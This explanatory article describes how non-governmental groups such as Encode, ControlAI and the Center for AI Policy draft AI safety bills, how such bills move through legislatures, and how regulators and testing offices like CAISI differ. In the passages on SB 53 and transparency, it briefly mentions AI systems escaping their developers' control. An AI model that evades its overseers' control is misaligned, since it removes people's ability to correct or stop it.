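# Non-governmental groups that draft AI safety laws, and how they differ from official regulators

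## What is a model bill, and who has to act before it becomes law?

A model bill is a complete proposed law that people outside a legislature write and that any lawmaker may adopt or adapt. Business groups, unions, charities and city governments all bring draft laws to legislators, and non-governmental organisations worried about advanced AI now do the same. Such groups sponsored SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI systems, and wrote a model bill for the US Congress. They also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which a member of the UK Parliament introduced in September 2026.

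A non-governmental group that drafts AI safety laws, or "drafting group", has no public authority. It can write "a developer shall report", but no developer has to obey until a legislature enacts those words. A regulator is a public body that can make binding rules, inspect or penalise, but only because a law, called its enabling statute, gives it those powers. Several people can each stop a group's draft before it gives a regulator any power.

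### The terms that AI bills depend on

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Courts can't apply a definition like that, so legislators use measurable thresholds. SB 53 covers models trained with a total of more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. In its staff analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that the computing threshold may quickly become outdated, since more efficient training could produce a dangerous model with less computing.

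SB 53 also sets a numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

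Preemption means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing laws on a subject. SB 53 preempts local regulation of frontier models, so a Californian city can't add its own rules. The larger dispute is over whether Congress should do the same to the states, which could block state laws that drafting groups have helped pass. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill with a three-year bar (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bar would apply to state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The dispute continued at the end of November, when *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) described EPIC's opposition to every federal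 preemption move since December 2025.

### One draft, from an office to the statute book

Suppose a small drafting group wants frontier developers to report dangerous incidents to a public office within days. Without needing anyone's permission, it writes a ten-page draft with definitions, the duty to report, a penalty and a starting date. *The Legislative Process*, the California State Senate's guide for citizens, says an idea for a bill "can come from anyone", and *Sources of Legislation*, on the Library of Congress's THOMAS site, describes the sources of federal bills as unlimited. At this point the group decides everything in the draft, but the draft has no legal force.

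Suppose the group starts in California, where the legislature documents each step unusually well. The group has to find a legislator to introduce the bill, who becomes its author and is responsible for it from then on. The group can pitch the bill, brief legislators and rewrite the text, but any legislator can decline to introduce it. California Globe advises organisations to have back-up choices, because they often don't get the author they wanted. If the deadline for introducing bills is close and the text isn't ready, an author can introduce a "spot bill", which makes trivial changes to the relevant part of the code as a placeholder for the real text.

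The author then sends the draft to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the lawyers who serve both houses. Chris Micheli (2024) stresses in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* that this office drafts all bills and amendments, even when an outsider has supplied every word. The author decides what the bill should do, and counsel puts it into legal form. The group can explain its intent through the author's staff. After that, the author introduces the bill, which gets a number and becomes a public document.

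The group starts to lose control of the bill's wording in committee. A rules committee assigns the bill to a policy committee, whose consultant writes an analysis. The members can pass the bill, amend it, send it to another committee, defeat it, or leave it in committee. A bill that costs the state money must also pass an appropriations committee. The author may propose amendments, and other members may do so over the author's objection. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines "hijack" as deleting a bill's contents and inserting a different subject, sometimes without the author's permission.

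The group may write to the committee and testify briefly. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September hearing on SB 53, shows that the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Two of the bill's three sponsoring organisations testified in support. The third's representative, like the others waiting to comment, could give only a name, an organisation and a position. The members then voted 12 to 1 on a text that no longer contained the independent audits required by an earlier version, and whose maximum penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million.

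Both houses must pass the same text. An ordinary bill needs 21 of the 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of the 80 in the Assembly; urgent bills and most that spend money need two-thirds. Only legislators may join the floor debate. The second house repeats the whole procedure, including committee review, and if it changes the bill, the first house has to agree or the two must negotiate through a conference committee. Throughout, the group can call members and rally its allies, but it can't amend the bill itself.

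The governor then has twelve days to sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Outsiders, like any citizen, may write to the governor. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the broader bill that preceded SB 53.

Most new laws take effect on 1 January, and officials then enforce them. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Under a similar law, the imaginary group could submit an incident report, as any member of the public can, but the office would have to review only those from developers.

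In California, a group can also propose a statute without finding a legislator to introduce it. If the group gathers signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast for governor at the last election, the statute goes on the ballot and voters decide whether it becomes law.

### Writing, supplying, advising, endorsing

People often say that a group was "behind" a bill, which can mean any of four things. Some of these are much stronger evidence of influence than others.

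A group may write the whole bill. Something close to this happened with a 2015 proposal to loosen California's carbon-market rules. KQED, in *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* (2015), reported that a manufacturers' association had asked "technical and legal experts" to draft the language. Ken Cooley, the assemblyman who introduced the proposal, readily told KQED that he had not drafted it himself.

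A group may also supply clauses or amendments for a bill that a legislator is already considering or carrying, which makes authorship harder to assign. In December 2014 Senator Jerry Hill held a private meeting about property taxes on aircraft, and two people who attended told KQED that the airlines had drafted bill language. Hill introduced a bill on the subject and rejected any suggestion that it was the airlines' bill, saying, "If a bill or an issue comes before me, I'm the author."

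Advising is an even looser form of involvement, in which a group comments on a text that someone else controls and the author can ignore the comment. Both supporters and opponents of a bill advise on it. For example, three business associations that opposed SB 53 "unless amended" asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They would have been supplying text, rather than advising, if they had sent the sentence to insert.

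A group can endorse a bill just by sending a letter. The committee's list of SB 53's supporters has more than fifty names, including the AI company Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute, an ironworkers' council and the advocacy group Encode, which appears under three slightly different names. An endorser may never have seen a draft before the public did, so being on the list isn't evidence that a group helped write the bill.

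Even a sponsor's exact share of the drafting can be unclear. The committee named Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of SB 53, a much larger role than endorsing it, but did not record who wrote which clause.

### The two meanings of "sponsor"

In Congress and many state legislatures, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. California calls that legislator the author, and a sponsor there is usually an outsider. The California Senate's glossary defines a sponsor as the legislator, "private individual, or group who develops a measure and advocates its passage". The term "organisational sponsor" is less likely to cause confusion when referring to an outside group.

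The two usages give different sponsors for SB 53, and both are correct. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a page on a national bill-tracking site, lists the bill's sponsorship as "Democrat 2", meaning two legislators. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Senate's floor analysis, lists three organisations under "SOURCE".

Most legislatures keep no such record of where a bill came from. California keeps one largely out of habit and convenience. The label goes back at least to the 1920s, and Capitol veterans told KQED that powerful interests used it to warn others off a bill they cared about. It also helps committee staff, who must analyse unfamiliar bills quickly, know whom to call. "Who is the source of the bill?" is among the first questions in the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *Background Information Request*. The bill author's office must complete this form, and the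 chair can delay the hearing until it does. One California State Senate committee also asks for the names of any sponsors it may contact.

No state law requires a legislator to name a bill's outside sponsor, and observers disagree about how many legislators do. The political scientist Mary Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, found an outside sponsor listed for 40 percent of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014. In the article's *Supporting Information*, Kroeger argues that there is a strong norm of disclosure. In the late 1980s, for example, undercover FBI agents wrote two bills as part of a corruption sting, and the official analyses listed the agents' fake companies as sponsors. A tobacco company is also openly listed as the sponsor of a bill from 2001–02.

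KQED's reporters got the opposite impression. Staff and lobbyists told them that legislators had become wary of the label after critical newspaper coverage in 2010, and the reporters found sponsors on only 15 percent of bills in 2013–14. Their method may explain some of the gap. *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* says that they searched the bill analyses for variations of "sponsored by", which could miss bills whose backers were listed only under "SOURCE". Kroeger's best anecdotes also predate the coverage that supposedly changed legislators' behaviour. A listed sponsor is good evidence that the group had a hand in the bill, but a blank, as on Hill's aircraft bill, is only weak evidence that no group did.

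### Why legislators accept outside text

Legislators use bills drafted by outside groups mostly because they are short of time and can't be expert in everything. Kroeger sorted about 8,500 Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 by subject and counted 1,076 on education, 907 on crime, 756 on health and 69 on technology. A legislator who votes on all of these and then takes up a bill on frontier AI must define a training threshold, decide what counts as losing control of a model, and defend both in public. At the SB 53 hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, said the best minds "may know, may not" where AI is heading.

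The bill author's staff fill in a form for the utilities committee that covers evidence of the problem, the existing law, earlier bills and what happened to each, the likely opposition and a reply to it. A drafting group that has spent a year on one subject can supply nearly all of this from its files. Some political scientists describe this kind of lobbying as a subsidy to legislators' own work.

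In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied which lawmakers use model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes pro-business laws across the US states. Lawmakers relied on these bills more when they lacked the time and resources to develop legislation themselves, and especially when they already sympathised with business. Having few staff therefore doesn't make legislators willing to accept text from any group.

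Inexperience seems to matter too, though some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. KQED's count of sponsored bills in California, where legislators serve under term limits, doesn't show that newcomers relied on them more. KQED pointed out that 464 of the 712 sponsored bills it counted in 2013–14 began in the Assembly, which had more newcomers than the Senate, but the Assembly also has twice as many members. That works out to about 5.8 sponsored bills per member in the Assembly and 6.2 in the Senate.

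Kroeger's comparison is better because it follows the same Assembly members over time. In their third term, they introduced about 3.4 fewer sponsored bills and about 4.3 fewer unsponsored bills than in their first, so part of the drop in sponsored bills came from introducing fewer bills overall. Kroeger still concludes that legislators move away from outside bills as they gain experience.

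## Which groups write bills on catastrophic AI risk?

More than a dozen non-governmental groups lobby on catastrophic AI risk, but only some of them have demonstrably written bills or helped to write them. The best evidence is either statutory text that a group has published under its own name or official records that name the group as a bill's source. Published text proves that the group can draft, but not that any lawmaker wants the result. A group named as a source worked on a real bill, though someone else may have written most of the clauses. Six groups have published such text, been named in such records, or both.

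### Groups with a published text or an official record

Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth organisation around 2020, when she was 15. It now works with family-values conservatives, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers, according to a podcast summary republished by Encode. A speaker biography calls its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, "a central figure" behind California's SB 53, and the official record supports this, since the state's Senate staff named Encode as a source of the bill. Encode also counts New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, among its victories. There is less evidence of Encode's role in Illinois's 2026 law. Its co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, called that law "the strongest AI safety law in the country", but this shows only that he endorsed it.

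The Secure AI Project was a sponsor of SB 53, and its part in the bill is easiest to see in a support letter that the California Legislature quoted at length in its floor analysis. The group and its allies matched the bill's duties to the recommendations of an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom, and in one case cited the exact paragraph of the bill, which shows how closely they knew the text. But they also wrote that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, who could update the definition of a large developer. By then, amendments had sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and given the Department of Technology the job of recommending new definitions. The letter evidently described an earlier version of the bill.

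The third source of SB 53, Economic Security California Action, is the state arm of a national group that works mainly on incomes and corporate power. It brought the bill a different constituency than the AI safety groups did.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research non-profit, co-sponsored SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It describes its work only in broad terms, as convening lawmakers, business leaders and engineers, building consensus and educating policymakers. It also supports whistleblower protections and "know-your-customer" reporting by providers of advanced models. None of this requires writing a bill, so the case for calling it a drafting group rests on SB 1047. Calvin worked there before moving to Encode, which suggests that few people do this work.

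Of the Washington groups, the Center for AI Policy has documented its bill drafting most clearly. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) presents the Responsible AI Act of 2025, a complete model bill with a section-by-section explainer and a cost estimate. The group had published an earlier version in 2024. It has since run out of money and stopped most of its work, but it still exists as a legal entity, trains young advocates, and offers free, confidential comments on draft bills with the help of volunteer experts. A post-mortem, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, attributes the closure partly to hiring mistakes and partly to funders who favoured research over advocacy.

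ControlAI, a British non-profit, has the strongest claim to have written a whole bill that reached a legislature. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) says that the group drafted it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article on the law firm Pinsent Masons' news site, also credits ControlAI with the text and says that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI had openly sought a parliamentarian to introduce the bill, and its page about its UK work invites any who would like to "table our bill" to get in touch.

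The six groups differ in size and reach as well as in the evidence for their drafting.

| Group | Origins, form and size | Main legislature | Text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Non-profit, founded around 2020 | California, with campaigns in New York and Congress | SB 53 (co-sponsor) | Active |
| Secure AI Project | Advocacy group | California | SB 53 (co-sponsor) | Active; signed a letter to the US Senate in September |
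| Economic Security California Action | State arm of a national advocacy group | California | SB 53 (co-sponsor) | National group signed the September letter |
| CAIS Action Fund | Lobbying arm of a research non-profit | California and Congress | SB 1047 (co-sponsor) | Active; signed the September letter |
| Center for AI Policy | Launched in 2023; a 501(c)(4), a US non-profit that may lobby freely; small Washington team | Congress | Responsible AI Act, 2024 and 2025 versions | Out of funding; most work has stopped |
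| ControlAI | UK not-for-profit company without shareholders; 9 to 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026; briefing UK lawmakers since November 2024 | UK Parliament, with work in the US, Canada and Germany | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Active; bill introduced in September |

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that only about three ControlAI employees worked on outreach to UK lawmakers, so a group doesn't need many people to get a bill introduced. Its two writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest. The conflict matters more for their very favorable verdict on ControlAI than for the headcount.

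### Groups that advise, propose or endorse

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has the skills to draft bills, but the evidence shows that it mostly advises. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes legal research, consulting for governments, academia and industry, and training through fellowships and events. LawAI's core team grew from 20 to 28 people that year, and its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. LawAI's lawyers may have written clauses for clients, as consultants sometimes do, but it is safer to call them advisers without a text or record that credits them with drafting.

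The Future of Life Institute, which endorsed SB 53, has offered policy proposals to Congress. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) offers recommendations that "can form the basis of legislation". Someone still has to turn such recommendations into definitions, duties and penalties, and much of the argument happens at that stage.

Fathom is harder to classify. It promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI developers manage their risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists four state laws from 2026 on independent verification or audits. Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, while California lets organisations earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to hire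 them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations, and Virginia has authorised a study. The paper cites Fathom for its definition of the concept and for polling in which 67 percent of respondents had a positive impression of it. That's good evidence that Fathom helped popularise the idea, but it doesn't show who wrote any of the four laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, opened a state-level operation in September 2026. According to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026), new staff will look across the country for bills that others have started and offer lawmakers their expertise. Roll Call reported that the group also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, whose district is in the state, "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation."

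Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, have drafted an international treaty rather than a bill. Governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the researchers can't simply give their draft to a legislator to introduce, as groups usually do with bills.

The Alliance for Secure AI mainly informs and comments. It writes a weekly brief on AI policy for officials and their staff. It also signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which asked for binding federal safety standards. The twenty signatories included Encode, the Secure AI Project, the CAIS Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports and Common Cause. Signing the letter, like being listed as a supporter of SB 53, isn't evidence that a group drafts bills.

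Similar aims are also poor evidence that two bills share an author. On 3 September 2026, days before Sobel introduced the British bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar ban for the United States. ControlAI was already lobbying Congress, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* credits neither ControlAI nor any other outside group with drafting the bill.

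### One complete bill or a few clauses

The Center for AI Policy wrote a complete bill, the Responsible AI Act, because it thought smaller measures wouldn't be enough. It admitted that the bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. A group that believes this has a reason to draft every policy it thinks is necessary, even if no congressional office will introduce the bill. Otherwise, lawmakers may assume the group considers politically easy measures safe enough.

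The Center for AI Policy hoped that congressional offices would use "some or all" of its complete bill, and offered to help them negotiate a compromise or split off a small part. For offices that found even a small part too much, it had three "bite-sized" proposals. It also said that it didn't need its name on the result. Legislators can accept text more easily on those terms, but outsiders then have trouble checking the group's influence. If an office had copied a section without credit, outsiders could find out only by comparing the wording or hearing about it from a staff member.

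ControlAI argues more strongly against partial measures. Its *Designing the DIP* says that existing plans "address only parts of the problem" and do so secretively. The DIP, or Direct Institutional Plan, is the group's own strategy. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sums it up as designing policies against superintelligence and then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process. According to lgonza, the UK team had held more than 160 meetings as part of this work by May 2026, and about half of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed its statement after being briefed. The statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is much easier to support than a specific criminal ban.

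But ControlAI has also worked on narrow clauses. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza reports that Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and ControlAI says it advised, so ControlAI's role was smaller than in the later bill. Part of the amendment's appeal was its wording, which could put the first definition of superintelligence into law if passed, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

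Such an amendment has a practical advantage over a complete bill from a backbencher, because the government will find time for its own bill, whereas private members' bills usually run out of time. But the amendment has to fit the subject of the government's bill, so a cyber security bill could include a clause about emergencies at data centres but not a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

People who want fewer rules can write complete bills too. The policy analyst Dean Ball published a full draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), that combined transparency for frontier AI with a three-year "national learning period". Ball wrote in the opening lines that this period was meant to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations", that is, the state laws that Encode and its allies were trying to pass.

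### States or national legislatures

The sponsors of SB 53 work mainly at the state level, where they have helped pass laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a press release quoted by Route Fifty that groups can no longer treat the states as "a secondary front" because industry is already investing heavily there. In an earlier statement quoted by Roll Call, he objected that Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling, stopping state lawmakers from dealing with new harms.

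OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the shared elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws could create "a de facto national standard". A developer would have little reason to build a separate safety process for each state if all three required roughly the same thing. These laws regulate OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in matching requirements, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives.

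There is even evidence that federal drafters copy wording from state laws. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, found in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that some transparency provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. This may be the best reason for a small group to start in a state, since a clause that one legislature has passed gives the next a tested text to copy. The copying doesn't show that such a group wrote the original provisions.

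Bullock nevertheless thinks that serious regulation will need the federal government. His main example is Illinois's audit law, which requires audits to follow accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The draft federal bill would have let an agency set minimum requirements for audits, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licences. He thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed, but that a state government has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for this work.

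Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said the group's mission was to "directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation." A federal law would cover the whole country, but the group depended on a single, crowded legislature and ran out of money before it succeeded. ControlAI works in more than one country. According to lgonza, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

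ControlAI also needs national governments because, unlike Encode, it wants an international ban, and California can't negotiate a treaty. Its British bill would oblige the UK government to seek one.

Federal preemption makes the choice between states and Congress urgent. Route Fifty reports that Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposed bar on state AI laws when they introduced the bill in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. The bar now focuses on catastrophic-risk reporting and independent safety verification, which spares many other state AI laws but affects the subjects Encode and the Secure AI Project have worked on in the states.

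Groups concerned about catastrophic risk disagree about whether this is a bad trade. Bullock, writing before the bill was introduced, called it "a very reasonable compromise" to replace state catastrophic-risk laws with strong federal ones on the same subjects, and predicted that most of the AI safety community would at least stay neutral. The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate in September instead asked for a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further, and warned against trading "strong state laws" for weaker federal standards. Much of the disagreement is about whether the federal rules would be strong.

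### Transparency, licensing or a ban

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow what they have published, but it doesn't specify which precautions they must take. Encode argues that transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections can improve safety without restricting developers much. It also argues that modest rules guard against drastic ones, because the public may demand far harsher regulation if governments do nothing and an accident on the scale of Chernobyl follows.

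Licensing would require a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. In spring 2026 the White House considered an order along these lines, and a news article on Encode's site collected objections to it. Calvin stressed that developers also need to keep monitoring and modifying a model after its release, which people might forget once the model has official approval. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. A barrier to release doesn't reduce those risks, and it lengthens the time in which only the company has access to the model. SB 53 regulates internal use lightly, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risks from that use.

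An obvious weakness of transparency requirements is that a developer can comply without revealing much. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose published framework describes its risk management in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to demand as much detail from xAI as its competitors provide.

Some of the groups that promoted transparency now want more than transparency. In the September letter, signers including Encode and the Secure AI Project told senators that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that the government, not the companies, should set them. A year earlier, both groups had sponsored SB 53, which lets developers write their own safety frameworks. They may have changed their minds after the summer's incidents, in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, or they may always have regarded SB 53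 as a first step. Either way, a group's bill is a poor guide to everything it wants, because the bill also reflects what the group thought could pass.

Independent verification falls between transparency and licensing. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, who would assess large frontier developers every six months. The government would control who does the checking without approving each model itself. Kalkar and colleagues warn that companies could still capture such a system if its designers don't specify who pays the verifiers and what access they get.

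ControlAI argues that none of this is enough for superintelligence, because no developer knows how to control such a system and a licence wouldn't change that. It has also argued against a blunter alternative, a moratorium on new data centres. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* objects that a moratorium would restrict only one part of the supply chain, that companies could build abroad or find other routes, and that Chinese firms could continue. The group would rather ban superintelligence itself and restrict the steps that lead to it.

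ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is much broader than its title suggests. It would criminalise developing AI systems that carry out AI research with substantial autonomy, which leading companies are already working towards. The law would therefore apply before superintelligence exists, when a ban could still prevent it. However, the bill puts ControlAI in direct conflict with the industry and, so far, with the British government. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

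## What can a regulator do that a drafting group cannot?

ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to develop certain AI systems, but if it became law, only public authorities could charge anyone with that crime, not ControlAI. The frontier AI laws that legislatures have passed rely on civil penalties instead, and leave enforcement to regulators and attorneys general. These laws give those officials fewer powers than readers might expect a regulator to have.

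| Power | Drafting group | Legislature | Advisory or testing office | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the text of a law | Yes | Yes | Usually through its department | Usually through its department |
| Make binding rules | No | Yes, by passing a law | No, only voluntary standards | Only if a statute allows it |
| Demand information | No, it can only ask | Yes, by law or subpoena | No, developers share it by agreement | Yes, within the statute's limits |
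| Inspect a company or model | Only by invitation | Rarely does so itself | Only with the developer's consent | Only if a statute allows it |
| Fine a company | No | Sets the penalty but doesn't collect it | No | Sometimes directly, sometimes by suing |
| Block a release | No | Yes, by passing a ban | No | Only if a statute allows it, which is rare |

A drafting group fully has only one of these powers, which is to propose text. It can use that power more freely than public bodies can, because the law restricts their lobbying.

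A regulator with rulemaking power can settle vague points in a statute without going back to the legislature. New York's regulators have this power under the RAISE Act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, as Justine Gluck explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. If the department decides that 10^26 operations is no longer a sensible threshold, someone has to write another bill, which a drafting group could do as well as anyone.

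Regulators can also see more than the public. Developers may redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but California requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. An attorney general could presumably demand that information in a lawsuit, while a drafting group has to work from the redacted version.

The states do little inspecting. Gluck notes that neither California's law nor New York's explicitly requires a developer to run any particular test. Illinois will require audits, but private auditors will carry them out.

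Among the states, New York comes closest to being able to block a release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement, which lists its owners, addresses and contacts but doesn't cover whether the model is safe. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

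### Private centers and government ones

These organisations' names are easy to confuse. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy are both private. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

CAISI has also changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

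The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models, often before release, when developers give it access. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The larger budget pays for more testing, but Parliament hasn't given the institute the power to require access or penalise developers that refuse.

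Neither office is therefore a full regulator. Both have the expertise a regulator would need, and developers may take their findings seriously, but companies can legally ignore them.

### How CAISI tests models without a statute

NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The office signs voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. It signed the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Testing by agreement can start quickly because it needs no new law, but the terms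 can change whenever the administration does.

Congress had still not formally authorised the center in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It had given the center up to $10 million for that fiscal year without specifying the center's purpose. This helps explain how a cabinet secretary could rename the center and change its emphasis without a vote.

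Later that month, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Obernolte that would give the center an enabling statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the center's funding is still disputed. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

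An enabling statute wouldn't necessarily turn CAISI into a regulator. Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft, published the same month, would have kept the center writing voluntary guidelines but also put it in charge of a compulsory system of private audits. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the draft set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day but gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were negotiating a separate AI safety bill in September.

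Control of the center has been moving towards the White House. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader at that point, after one director had lasted days and the next a few months.

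Critics quoted by ABC News worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both groups could be right. An enabling statute could protect the center, but only if Congress used it to fix the center's duties and specify who appoints its director.

The same report slightly overstates the case when it says that the center has stopped publishing its research. The center still publishes advice on testing. NIST lists its draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 2027, as well as guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. But the center now publishes less about what its own tests find, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped appearing.

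### The June 2026 order and the argument over "voluntary"

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a two-step process for frontier models. First, agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Second, developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but it doesn't name CAISI.

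The order also doesn't create a licensing scheme. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably couldn't have created such a scheme alone anyway. US courts expect Congress to give clear authority for decisions of great economic and political importance, and requiring a licence for every frontier model would surely be one.

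Events later that month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. It calls the result de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. It adds that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

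In the Fable case, the government blocked a release, which is the strongest power in the table. This power was de facto because the government used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Officials don't always need an AI statute to stop an AI company, but they do need some statute, and a drafting group has no comparable authority.

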